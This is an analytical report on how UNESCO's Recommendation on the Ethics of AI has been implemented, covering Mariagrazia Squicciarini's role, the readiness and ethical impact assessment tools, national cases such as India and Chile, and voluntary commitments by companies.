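# Mariagrazia Squicciarini and the implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

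## What did UNESCO's member states agree to, and what is Squicciarini's part in carrying it out?

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. On 23 November 2021, its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at its General Conference. The Recommendation is a non-binding global standard for how governments should use and regulate AI. Mariagrazia Squicciarini, an economist, is one of the UNESCO officials who have since tried to get governments and companies to apply it. By May 2022 she was Chief of the Executive Office in UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, which is responsible for the Recommendation, and she still held that post in February 2026.

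Squicciarini shared the work with several others. Gabriela Ramos headed the sector for most of that period, and Dafna Feinholz led the drafting of the Recommendation. Press reports sometimes confuse who did what, and at least one misstates the Recommendation's legal status.

### A standard without legal force

A UNESCO convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation doesn't require ratification. The General Conference adopts it, and each government then decides what to do about it. In November 2019 the General Conference instructed UNESCO's Director-General to prepare a standard on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation", so member states chose a standard without legal force before the drafting was done.

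In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference recommends that member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis" and take appropriate steps, including new laws, in line with their own constitutions. If a parliament bans social scoring after reading the Recommendation, the ban binds people in that country because parliament passed it.

There is no court or complaints body for the Recommendation, and no penalty for a government that ignores it. Governments should set up "strong enforcement mechanisms" against harm from AI systems within their own countries, but nothing comparable applies to the governments themselves. They monitor their own policies, and they "may wish to consider" tools such as an ethics commission or an AI observatory. UNESCO's part is to supply methods and evidence. (UNESCO's constitution does oblige members to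 put recommendations before their competent authorities and to report on what they have done. A government can meet that duty without applying anything.)

The word "must" appears in the Recommendation, often next to a reference to human rights law. States already have these human rights duties under treaties they have joined, and under a final clause the Recommendation neither replaces nor alters those duties.

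At a July 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025), Feinholz said UNESCO's experience contradicts the common assumption that nobody will comply without a binding instrument. She said non-binding texts are useful because they deal with the ethical issues behind a technology, so they stay relevant when the technology changes, and because they let each state adapt the framework to its own circumstances.

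The wording of the Recommendation gives her first reason some support. Its drafters declined to fix a single definition of AI, since any definition would need to change over time. They instead described AI systems broadly, as ones that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". The General Conference adopted the text a year before ChatGPT came out, yet it already covers chatbots for children and a user's ability to tell whether they are dealing with a machine. Her second reason also points to a weakness, because a government that can adapt the framework can skip the expensive parts. Her remark about compliance needs checking against what governments have done, since she led the drafting.

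### From values to policy

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs, and its core has three layers. At the top are four values:

- human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles then turn these ideals into something closer to rules of conduct:

1. **Proportionality and do no harm.** Whoever chooses an AI method should be able to justify it by a legitimate aim. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
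2. **Safety and security.** Developers and users should prevent both accidental harm and vulnerability to attack.
3. **Fairness and non-discrimination.** People should have an effective remedy against biased decisions.
4. **Sustainability.** Assessment of social, economic and environmental effects should be continuous.
5. **Privacy and data protection.** Algorithmic systems need privacy impact assessments.
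6. **Human oversight.** It should always be possible to trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. As a rule, humans should keep life-and-death decisions.
7. **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and be able to ask why.
8. **Responsibility and accountability.** This covers audits and protection for whistle-blowers.
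9. **Awareness and literacy.** The public should learn enough about AI to make informed decisions about using it.
10. **Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance.** Affected groups should take part in governing AI, and governance should keep up with the technology.

The Recommendation acknowledges that its values and principles can conflict. For example, fuller transparency may expose private data. The Recommendation does not rank them, so each conflict must be assessed in context. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate.

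Most of this would have been familiar in 2021. In slides from May 2022 titled *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Squicciarini wrote that "Principles were there for many years" and presented the detailed actions as the new part. Those actions make up the third layer, which covers eleven policy areas and is addressed mainly to governments. Two of the areas, ethical impact assessment and governance, are about method. The other nine are data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; and health.

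Gender is a good test of whether the policy areas add anything. Under the fairness principle, those who build and use AI should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results. It's hard to say when anyone has met or failed that standard. The gender chapter has seven paragraphs, and they are a good deal more specific. Governments should:

- set aside dedicated money in public budgets for gender-responsive schemes
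- include a gender action plan in national digital policy
- direct public innovation and research funds to inclusive programmes and companies, and encourage private funders to do the same
- develop and enforce policies against harassment
- use incentives to bring more women into AI research, company boards and senior management

The chapter also lists gaps that governments should close, including those in pay, access to digital technology and unpaid care work. According to Squicciarini's slides, women held 25% of tech jobs, and 3% of female students in higher education chose courses in information and communication technology.

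An official could go through this list and check, for example, whether the budget contains such a line or the digital strategy has a gender action plan. Nobody can check "fairness" that way. But the chapter contains no amounts, dates or target shares, so a token sum would satisfy the wording about dedicated funds. The policy areas make it possible to check whether a government has done a given kind of thing, but are much less help in judging whether it has done enough.

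The data chapter is similar, though closer to ordinary legislation. The privacy principle is a general duty of respect, while under the data chapter people should be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems (with some exceptions), with independent oversight. Governments should also have the quality of training data evaluated continually. Europeans already have rights of access and erasure under data protection law, so the chapter adds little for them on that point. It matters more in a country that is writing its first data protection law.

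### Why the sources disagree about 193 and 194 states

UNESCO's member states, which numbered 193 according to Squicciarini's 2022 slides, adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. The United States was not among them, having left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, bringing membership to 194. Membership was still 194 when the General Conference met in Samarkand in late 2025, according to Monte Carlo Living's *Monaco Reaffirms Its Commitment to UNESCO at the 43rd General Conference* (2025).

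So 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, and UNESCO later had 194 members. Some writers confuse the two figures. Schenker, for example, writes in *Interview Of The Week*, a profile of Ramos, that 194 countries adopted the standard. The total will change again when a new US withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO, Azoulay*.

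Das (2025) made a more serious mistake in *UNESCO's Ethical AI Blueprint*, a May 2025 article in an Indian business outlet built around an interview with Squicciarini. Das described the text as "Now binding on all 194 member states". This is false because the provisions are voluntary, and neither the passage of time nor a new member joining has changed that. The sentence is outside quotation marks and Das did not attribute it to Squicciarini, so citing it as her view would be wrong. Later in the article, Das described UNESCO as a collaborative partner rather than a regulator, which is much more accurate.

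### Squicciarini's post

Squicciarini came to UNESCO from economic research. According to a speaker biography, AI Data & Analytics Network's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, she has a doctorate in economics from the University of Essex and spent more than ten years at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. She was a senior economist and head of unit in its directorate for science, technology and innovation. While there, she co-wrote two 2021 studies that the 2022 slides draw on, one on the growth of AI-related hiring across countries and the other on the skills those jobs require in the United States.

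The slides, dated 25 May 2022, are also the earliest firm evidence of her UNESCO post. They show her in the executive office six months after member states adopted the Recommendation, and they list the tools UNESCO planned to offer governments. Nothing in the slides or the biography connects her with the drafting.

The biography is undated, but it advertises a conference on Tuesday 17 September, which fits 2024. It lists her as Chief of Executive Office and "Director a.i." (acting director), without specifying what she was director of. According to the biography, she "supervises, coordinates, steers and helps advance" policy work on social change. The ethics of AI is one part of that work, which also includes youth, sport and anti-doping, inclusion, anti-racism and gender.

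The most recent dated record of her in the post is from 20 February 2026, when she moderated a panel UNESCO held with the Indian government. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) gives her name only as "Maria Grazia", but the job title is the same, and she introduced herself as a microeconomist who studies innovation. It is uncertain whether she has kept the post since then, because UNESCO was reorganising the top of her sector at the time.

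### Who else was responsible

Ramos had the senior role, heading the sector from 2020 as Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences (Mexico News Daily, 2025). Schenker says she led the AI ethics initiative from July 2020 and credits her with launching the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which UNESCO uses to assess how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically. That account comes from Ramos's campaign to become Director-General, and descriptions of candidates' achievements tend to be generous during campaigns. Still, the dates fit, since the General Conference had ordered the Recommendation before she arrived, and she headed the sector during its adoption and first years of implementation.

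By July 2025, Feinholz was acting director of the Division of Research, Ethics and Inclusion and had been in charge of UNESCO's work on bioethics and the ethics of science for 16 years. She made a narrower claim, telling the session that she had led the "process of the elaboration" of the Recommendation. This is compatible with Ramos's role, since Feinholz ran the drafting within the sector that Ramos headed.

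Responsibility also extended beyond the sector. Tawfik Jelassi was Assistant Director-General for a different sector, Communication and Information. At the February 2026 panel, Tim Curtis, UNESCO's regional director for South Asia, called him "a pivotal figure" in the organisation's AI ethics work. Curtis's regional office, India's technology ministry and the law firm Ikigai Law started the consultation for India's readiness assessment.

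It is less clear who has headed Social and Human Sciences since Ramos. She still held the post on 25 April 2025, when *Leading UNESCO with inclusiveness, innovation and impact* (Kandaramage, 2025) covered her candidacy. Khaled El-Enany of Egypt won that contest. An undated World Economic Forum profile, *Gabriela Ramos*, lists her as a senior fellow at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, above an older biography that gives her UNESCO title.

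By April 2026 the post was vacant. *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), a chart of UNESCO's leadership published by Japan's education ministry (MEXT), lists the post as "vacant", followed by Lidia Arthur Brito's name in brackets. The entry for Natural Sciences is the same. Brito had become head of Natural Sciences in November 2023, according to the United Nations, and by the time of the chart her main post was in external relations. She was most likely looking after both science sectors until UNESCO found permanent heads. At the February panel, however, Squicciarini called Jelassi "my ADG" (Assistant Director-General). He may have been covering her sector at that point, or she may just have been speaking as a colleague.

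UNESCO then advertised a single post to head both its natural sciences sector and its social and human sciences sector. The vacancy notice, *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), had a closing date of 12 May and lists helping states manage the ethical implications of technology among the duties. In September, Deputy Director-General Åsa Regnér spoke for UNESCO at the opening of its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

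The evidence supports describing Squicciarini as a senior official who coordinated the sector's work, including AI ethics, and often presented it in public. To say she "led the implementation" is too strong. "Supervises" and "steers" do imply authority over staff and programmes, but they come from a speaker biography, which speakers or their offices usually supply. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is her acting directorship. If she was acting director of the ethics division, a post Feinholz held by July 2025, then she did lead a large part of the work for a while.

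## How does UNESCO help a government apply the Recommendation?

UNESCO identifies what a country lacks, recommends changes and puts officials in touch with outside experts. Squicciarini's 2022 slides set out a plan for this, and UNESCO has since built nearly all of it. There is much less evidence that governments have changed laws or created institutions as a result.

### The 2022 plan and what became of it

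Squicciarini listed two assessment tools, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which covers a whole country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which covers a single AI system. The plan also included work on institutional capacity, "knowledge products" (studies and guides), an observatory, a Global Forum, and the networks Women4EthicalAI and AI Experts without Borders.

UNESCO launched both tools on 13 December 2022 at the first Global Forum, in Prague, according to its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the manual for the RAM. The Forum has since met in Slovenia in 2024, Bangkok in 2025 and Riyadh in 2026. The Bangkok meeting had more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum on the Ethics* by IRCAI, a research centre that works with UNESCO on the Forum's academic side.

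The observatory is a website. Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, describes it as a collection of country profiles and global statistics, with a "lab" where experts publish research and policy advice.

UNESCO was still setting up its expert network in 2023. By November 2025 the network had more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, UNESCO (2025) told the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The experts advise governments on policy when asked, mainly using the two assessment tools, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. UNESCO also has Women4EthicalAI.

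Building institutional capacity is harder to mark as complete because the work has no end point. One example is UNESCO's project with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure to help the public bodies that supervise AI. In late 2025, UNESCO was also working on two knowledge products, a toolkit about AI and nature and a study of AI and gender.

### How a readiness assessment works

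Most of this help depends on the RAM, since UNESCO uses its results to decide what support a country needs. An assessment starts when a government asks for one, or when UNESCO's offices identify a suitable country. UNESCO then looks for senior political backing, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes:

- UNESCO staff and the country's National Commission for UNESCO
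- the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, and other relevant ministries
- academics, preferably from law, public policy, economics and computer science
- civil society and the private sector

UNESCO's manual is inconsistent about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with support from the national team. In the annex, the national team leads, and UNESCO "could" hire a consultant to coordinate the assessment. This matters because the national team includes officials from the ministries whose work is being assessed.

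The questionnaire opens with general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government plans to set up an AI ethics commission. The rest covers five dimensions:

| Dimension | Sample question | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the national AI strategy include a budget for the measures it recommends? | Yes or no, with details |
| Social and cultural | Is there online content to train AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? | Yes or no, with details |
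| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics are there per head? | A number |
| Economic | What share of job vacancies requires AI-related skills? | A percentage |
| Technical and infrastructural | How far away is the closest data centre? | A distance in kilometres |

For questions about laws and policies, the team usually has to name the document and link to it. If there is no such law, the team should report whether one is on the way. Many of the numbers come from public datasets, so UNESCO can fill them in beforehand. The team may leave some questions blank as long as it covers every category.

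At the launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a work plan. There is sometimes another meeting midway. At the concluding workshop, a wider group comments on a draft report. UNESCO then publishes the final country report on its observatory, with a roadmap naming the institutions that the country should build or strengthen. A government can ask for another assessment later to track its progress.

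### What the questionnaire misses

The RAM is good at establishing whether a law, policy or institution exists, but weaker at establishing whether it works. UNESCO asks more than 20 times in the questionnaire whether anyone has assessed the efficacy of a law or policy, but a "yes" doesn't show whether the assessment found it effective. The questionnaire has no question about how many people have complained of harm from an AI system, or how many of them got a remedy.

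There is also a gap around what the state itself does with AI. The Recommendation rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, yet none of the questions is about whether the government uses AI for either. The closest one is about whether the government informs people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. (Teams are free to add information that UNESCO hasn't requested, but a team that includes several ministries seems unlikely to volunteer this.)

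Many of the numerical questions are about the size of the AI industry. They cover patents, data centres, data scientists and "Kaggle grandmasters", the top-ranked users of a data science competition site. UNESCO treats this capacity as part of readiness because a country needs some AI industry of its own to develop systems that suit its population. That seems right, but it means a country can improve on many indicators without governing AI any better.

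UNESCO gives no overall score and says it doesn't aim to rank countries, but comparisons still appear. El Salvador's assessment, for example, presents the country as a regional leader on readiness indicators, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

### India

India's assessment took about 18 months. UNESCO worked with the government's IndiaAI Mission and Ikigai Law, the implementing partner, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy. Between late 2024 and June 2025 they held five consultations, two in Delhi and one each in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati.

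More than 600 people from government, start-ups, research and civil society took part in the consultations, according to UNESCO (2026). The last one, on 3 June 2025, had over 200 participants, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau in *UNESCO and MeitY Host the 5th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment* (2025). Participants split into groups on governance, infrastructure, workforce readiness and the use of AI in particular sectors, with a separate group on young people's role in AI.

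The assessors also used desk research, focus groups and interviews. They organised the material under four headings (governance, use cases, workforce readiness, and infrastructure and investment) instead of the manual's five dimensions. The manual allows for adaptation to each country, but this change makes the results harder to compare with those of other countries, and the social and cultural questions don't clearly fit under any of the four headings.

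At the second consultation, in January 2025, Squicciarini described the RAM as a comprehensive snapshot of a country's AI landscape, including its infrastructure, legislation and main stakeholders. She also said that involving a wide range of people helps to identify opportunities and deal with possible drawbacks.

At the launch of the report in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, Squicciarini moderated a conversation with Vilas Dhar, who runs the McGovern Foundation. Eunsong Kim, who heads social and human sciences at UNESCO's South Asia office, presented the findings. According to the public record, Squicciarini explained and promoted the assessment, while the regional office did much of the local work. She may have done more in private, since the manual provides for someone at headquarters to support each national team.

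The findings are mostly favourable. India has 16% of the world's AI talent, applicants have filed for over 86,000 AI patents since 2010, and the country has made progress on multilingual AI and digital public services. But in a population of more than 1.4 billion, the patent figure amounts to only about 60 applications per million people over some 15 years. The manual's indicator is patents *granted* per head, which would be lower still.

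On the negative side, UNESCO found that India needs a comprehensive analysis of gaps in its laws. It also needs better plans for workers, particularly those in the informal sector, so that AI doesn't widen inequality. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, a summary from a civil society project, adds weak coordination between national and regional authorities. The recommendations include:

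- reviewing AI risks and existing law across sectors
- writing guidelines with AI developers and deployers on how to apply ethical principles
- improving coordination between the central government and the states
- widening access to good datasets through AIKosh, a government platform
- building public trust through governance, procurement and awareness
- preparing workers for AI, with ethics as part of the training
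- considering environmental effects when planning AI infrastructure
- promoting diversity in the AI workforce and in research

An 18-month assessment with a legal component led to a recommendation for a legal review, which is a little disappointing. Procurement looks more promising to me, because a government can often change what it requires of its suppliers without passing a law.

The report assigns responsibilities to particular institutions, so people can later check whether each did its part. But UNESCO's summary of the roadmap contains no deadlines or budgets. Neither UNESCO nor CADE credits the assessment with a change in Indian law, though the launch was only in February and it would be early to expect one.

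### Chile

Chile's report came out in 2023, so there has been more time for results to appear. UNESCO spent a year on it with the government and the firm Foresight Consultancy. They consulted more than 300 people, including members of the general public, who were not consulted in India.

UNESCO found fast networks and rapidly growing investment in AI, but access to high-speed fixed networks was 70% in urban areas and only 10% in rural areas. Some of the data was already old. The figures for household internet access were from 2017, and those for public research spending (0.34% of GDP) were from 2020.

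UNESCO recommended stronger data protection and cybersecurity laws, regulatory sandboxes (where companies test products under a regulator's supervision) and AI strategies for individual municipalities. It also proposed a specialised body to oversee AI policy, according to Indice Latam.

Chile's laws and institutions changed afterwards. In its November 2025 submission, UNESCO pointed to a framework law on cybersecurity, a new national cybersecurity agency, a technical standard for open data, a strategy for managing public data and a relaunched open data portal.

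I don't think the cybersecurity law is good evidence that the RAM works, though. The government sent that bill to Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the RAM. The data protection law Chile passed in 2024 also began earlier, as a 2017 bill. The assessment may have helped with the details or added some pressure to finish, but it can't have started either reform.

Chile's national AI policy is a better candidate. UNESCO wrote its recommendations partly for the update of that policy, and the government published a new version in May 2024. The government also sent Congress a bill to regulate AI that month, but UNESCO's later list of Chile's steps includes neither an AI law nor the specialised body.

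### How many countries have finished, and what has changed?

By November 2025 the RAM was under way in more than 70 countries, over a third of UNESCO's members, up from more than 50 when UNESCO announced the Chile report. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*, CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* and PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describe the start of three national assessments.

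UNESCO did not say in the November submission how many assessments had been completed. Findings are public for at least eight countries. Chile, India, El Salvador and Bangladesh have reports, and the one for Bangladesh is available as UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). UNESCO has also quoted results from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. The number of completed assessments is probably much higher than eight, since UNESCO refers to 28 in Africa alone, although some of those may be unfinished.

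The UN Development Programme, which runs a similar series of national assessments, is clearer about this. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 assessments completed and 10 more under way as of July 2026.

Outside donors pay for much of UNESCO's programme. The McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries and the Japanese government in 24, and a project with European Commission support covers 18. That makes 57 countries if none is counted twice. The growth from 50 to 70 countries therefore partly reflects UNESCO's fundraising, which makes it weaker evidence of governments' interest in AI ethics.

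UNESCO's account of the obstacles is mostly about shortages:

- In Chile, ministries struggled to coordinate on data quality and sharing.
- In Senegal, developers trained farming and environmental tools on data from French-speaking cities, and the tools failed in rural areas and other languages.
- In South Africa, 15% of people had basic digital skills, against about 44% globally.
- Indonesia spent 0.2% of GDP on research and development.
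- In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, against 44% in urban areas.

These problems are real, but UNESCO listed them in answer to a question about using AI for science and innovation. They explain why a country might struggle to use AI more than why it might fail to restrain it. The list doesn't include the case of a government that has the means to apply the Recommendation but would prefer not to. UNESCO does acknowledge in the manual that "specific political challenges" can hold a country back.

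The reports that governments owe UNESCO could fill some of this gap, but UNESCO relied on RAM findings in its submission and cited none of the government reports.

The most relevant independent criticism is of UNESCO as a whole. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026), the UN system's oversight body, found "uneven coordination between Headquarters, field offices and institutes", which slows decisions and makes it harder for sectors to work together. The inspectors weren't assessing the RAM, but it depends on coordination between headquarters and field offices, because field offices deliver the assessments with support from headquarters.

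UNESCO noted in its response that the review took place under the previous administration, and that the final report came out after a new Director-General took office and began reforms. This context is useful but not a reason to doubt the finding.

Groups that held side events at the 2025 Forum committed to exploring how their ideas could help UNESCO refine the RAM, according to BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*. UNESCO was already revising the RAM with McGovern funding.

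### What the Riyadh forum added

The fourth Global Forum took place in September 2026. In the call for research papers, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), the organisers described the Recommendation's fifth anniversary as an opportunity to take stock of its implementation. Before the meeting, Director-General Khaled El-Enany said that countries were increasingly turning the principles into policies, strategies and institutions, according to the Saudi news site Ajel.

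About 1,200 people attended, with more than 100 speakers and over 30 sessions and workshops, according to Xinhua's Arabic service. The opening speeches were largely about the need to put principles into practice. Abdullah Alghamdi, head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, said countries should start from common principles but adapt policies to their own priorities and cultures, Xinhua reported. Reports from the opening mention no new commitment by states.

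Alghamdi gave the most specific evidence of government action at the opening. He listed four Saudi measures: a personal data protection law from 2021, AI ethics principles from 2022, and a national framework for managing AI risks and a set of AI ethics badges, both from 2026. He also said a national programme had taught the basics of AI to more than a million people.

The data protection law is the only item on the list that is clearly binding, and Saudi Arabia issued it in September 2021, two months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO's influence on the 2022 principles is more plausible, because Alghamdi described them as consistent with the Recommendation, but it is unclear whether anyone has to follow those principles.

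## How does UNESCO try to change what companies do?

UNESCO has no authority over companies. It tries to influence them through questions it gives governments to ask before buying an AI system, and through promises that companies make in public. So far the questions look more useful, mainly because a buyer can write the answers into a contract.

### How the Ethical Impact Assessment works

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), or EIA, is a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies, since such purchases are one of the main ways algorithms get into sensitive public services. Companies can also use it on their own systems. Officials often can't see how the product they are buying works, so they can send parts of the questionnaire to bidders and use the answers to choose between them.

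The team should start while the system is still at the design stage, return to the assessment during procurement, and repeat it at regular intervals once the system is in use. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The team describes the system, its aim and its users, and says whether people can opt out of its output or challenge it. It also explains why it prefers AI to a method without algorithms.
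2. The team checks that the system isn't for social scoring or mass surveillance, and considers whether somebody else could adapt it for either.
3. The team names the person with the final say over the project. It works out who the system will affect, including those with the least power to influence it, and plans how to consult them.
4. The team answers questions on safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, accountability and public awareness. Those on data include what personal data the system uses, whether people consented and when the data will be deleted. Those on oversight include whether a human reviews decisions before they take effect, and who can override them.
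5. Under each of these headings, the team lists the possible benefits and harms and rates them.

### A hypothetical city

Suppose a city receives 40,000 benefit claims a year, about 800 of them fraudulent, and wants software to rank them by their risk of fraud. If its staff investigate 4,000 claims a year, the most they can handle, even a perfect ranking would put about 3,200 honest people under investigation.

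Before inviting bids, the city has to explain why it prefers software to random checks or a few simple rules. It also has to consider whether the ranking amounts to social scoring. A ranking based on missing documents probably doesn't, but one that uses people's social media comes much closer. The city then consults claimants, caseworkers and advice charities.

If a bidder trained its model on the city's past investigations, and investigators used to concentrate on a few poor districts, the model would tend to rank people from those districts higher, whether or not they cheat more. Some of the EIA's questions should reveal this, such as whether the team has analysed the data for historical bias and whether accuracy differs between groups.

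The city then rates the harm from delaying an honest person's payment:

| What the team rates | Choices | The city's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Moderate/minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious, because some people can't pay their rent while they wait |
| Scope | Who the harm affects, and over what period | Claimants and their families, in the short to medium term |
| Remediability | High, medium, low, very low | Low, because a late payment doesn't undo an eviction |
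| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | Very high, if payments stop during investigations |

After the ratings, the team says how much its existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else it will do. It also specifies when it would stop the system immediately, and when it would instead investigate and offer redress within a set time. The city might keep paying people during an investigation, which would remove most of the harm. It might promise to settle complaints within ten days, and to switch off the software if it wrongly flags disabled claimants much more often than others.

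The EIA doesn't require the city to do any of this. It has no formula for combining the ratings and no pass mark, and UNESCO acknowledges that severity depends partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". A city could rate a serious harm as very likely, write a weak plan and buy the software anyway. UNESCO doesn't require an outside reviewer, and it only encourages government bodies to publish the completed assessment.

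A contract can make up for some of this. UNESCO suggests using the EIA to draft the supplier's obligations, so the city could require the supplier to report error rates for different groups every six months. The supplier would then have a legal duty to the city, even in a country with no AI law.

The harm a system can do also depends heavily on its aim. In UN News' *How to develop 'ethical AI' and avoid potential dangers*, Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, described a real system that the country's social benefits agency uses to predict which people are least likely to claim money they are entitled to. The agency then sends staff to visit them. A false alarm there leads to an unnecessary visit, whereas in the hypothetical city it could lead to someone losing their home. Etcheverry didn't say whether the agency had carried out an EIA.

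### What eight organisations promised in Slovenia

In February 2024, at UNESCO's second Global Forum in Kranj, Slovenia, eight organisations signed a commitment to work with UNESCO on ethical AI. They were Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, the food technology company INNIT and GSMA, which represents mobile network operators.

The commitment is two pages long. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, an article by a Nigerian press freedom group, describes its main points:

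- On human rights, the signatories accepted that businesses share the duty to guarantee and respect them when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI.
- On testing, they agreed that checks before release are essential but insufficient, and that they also need to assess and reduce risks after release.
- On remedy, they agreed to look for adverse effects and take timely measures to prevent, mitigate or remedy them "in line with domestic legislation".

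The point about testing after release is the most useful, since companies keep updating and retraining AI systems that people already use. The point about remedy is weaker because the summary mentions no complaints procedure, and the reference to domestic legislation may mean that it offers little to people in countries with little relevant law.

UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, said the agreement "compels" companies to play their full role in guaranteeing human rights. UN News' *World News in Brief* went further, reporting that it compels them to "fully guarantee" those rights. Both descriptions are too strong. Neither UNESCO nor Media Rights Agenda mentions a duty to report, an auditor or a penalty for breaking the agreement.

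Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, presented the agreement publicly. Neither account mentions Squicciarini, so there is no basis for saying she negotiated it.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were not among the eight, and UNESCO doesn't appear to have announced any of them as a signatory since. This is a large gap, because many other companies build products on these developers' models. Microsoft and LG AI Research develop their own models, but most of the signatories matter more as users or sellers of AI than as developers of the most capable systems.

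### The Business Council

UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI is a standing group in which companies exchange experience. Microsoft and Telefónica were its first co-chairs. In 2024, UNESCO tasked it with improving companies' technical skills in AI ethics, helping to design and implement the EIA, and contributing to regional regulation.

The last two involve an obvious conflict of interest, since the members sell AI and would benefit from an easy assessment or a light law. But companies know things about their systems that UNESCO doesn't, so it would be odd to design the EIA without them. The sensible safeguard would be to publish what each member proposed, which UNESCO doesn't seem to have done.

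UNESCO doesn't seem to publish a full, current list of the Council's members, but public statements identify Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce and the Australian telecoms company Telstra. According to TechFinitive's *Telstra joins the UNESCO Business Council for Ethics of AI*, Telstra was the sixth member worldwide. At least three of the eight signatories were therefore outside the Council just before Telstra joined, so signing the agreement is separate from joining the Council.

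Salesforce made extra promises when it joined. UNESCO announced that the company would conduct impact assessments, promote the Recommendation to other businesses and run awareness campaigns. The promise of impact assessments would be the easiest to check if Salesforce had also promised to publish them.

The Council has started to form national chapters. Uruguay's is the first in Latin America, and the country's Chamber of Information Technologies leads it, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council*. The chapter installed its board in March 2026, with the chief compliance officer of Quanam, a member company, as vice president. For that year, it planned to bring ethical practices into business operations, build technical skills and promote Uruguay as a regional model.

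### What holds the signatories to their word?

There is no public sign of a progress report under the agreement, an ethical impact assessment completed by any signatory, an independent audit of compliance or a consequence for a breach. Companies may have done some of this privately, but outsiders can't check whether they are keeping their promises, so the agreement gives outsiders little reason to trust them more than before.

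The companies' own accounts don't establish whether signing changed what they do. In 2024, UN News asked Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president, what signing meant in practice. She described Microsoft's office of responsible AI, whose staff include sociologists and anthropologists as well as engineers. She also described its "red teaming", in which testers try to make an AI system do harmful things so that the company can fix the problem. She said Microsoft wanted to share the same principles with its competitors, though not necessarily the details of how its technology works.

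These are worthwhile practices, but Microsoft set up that office in 2019, two years before the Recommendation and five before the agreement. Her answer is evidence that Microsoft was already doing some of what it promised, but not that the promise changed anything. Telstra, similarly, had helped to test Australia's AI ethics principles before it joined the Council, according to a press release carried by Total Telecom. Companies that already have an ethics programme can join with little extra effort, and are probably the most likely to join.

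Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, gave a more detailed account at the February 2026 panel that Squicciarini moderated. In Digital Watch's transcript, she says she spends her days testing products and making sure customers can see what an AI system is doing and adjust it, for example by deciding when an AI agent should hand a case to a human. Customers want to know how to tell if something goes wrong, and which part of AI ethics is their responsibility rather than Salesforce's. Goldman admitted that the answers aren't yet mature.

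She also argued that organisations won't expand their use of AI unless they trust it to work. This incentive is real and doesn't depend on UNESCO, but it is limited because the customer is often not the person at risk. In the benefits example, the customer is the city, which might be satisfied with software that treats some claimants unfairly.

### Evidence from outside the companies

The broadest evidence on company conduct is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. About 44% publicly communicate an AI strategy and 40% report oversight of AI by the board or a committee. The figures for day-to-day practice are much lower:

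- 72% report no impact assessment of their AI
- of the companies that do report one, 11% report an environmental impact assessment and 7% a human rights one
- 12% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems
- 13% say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework

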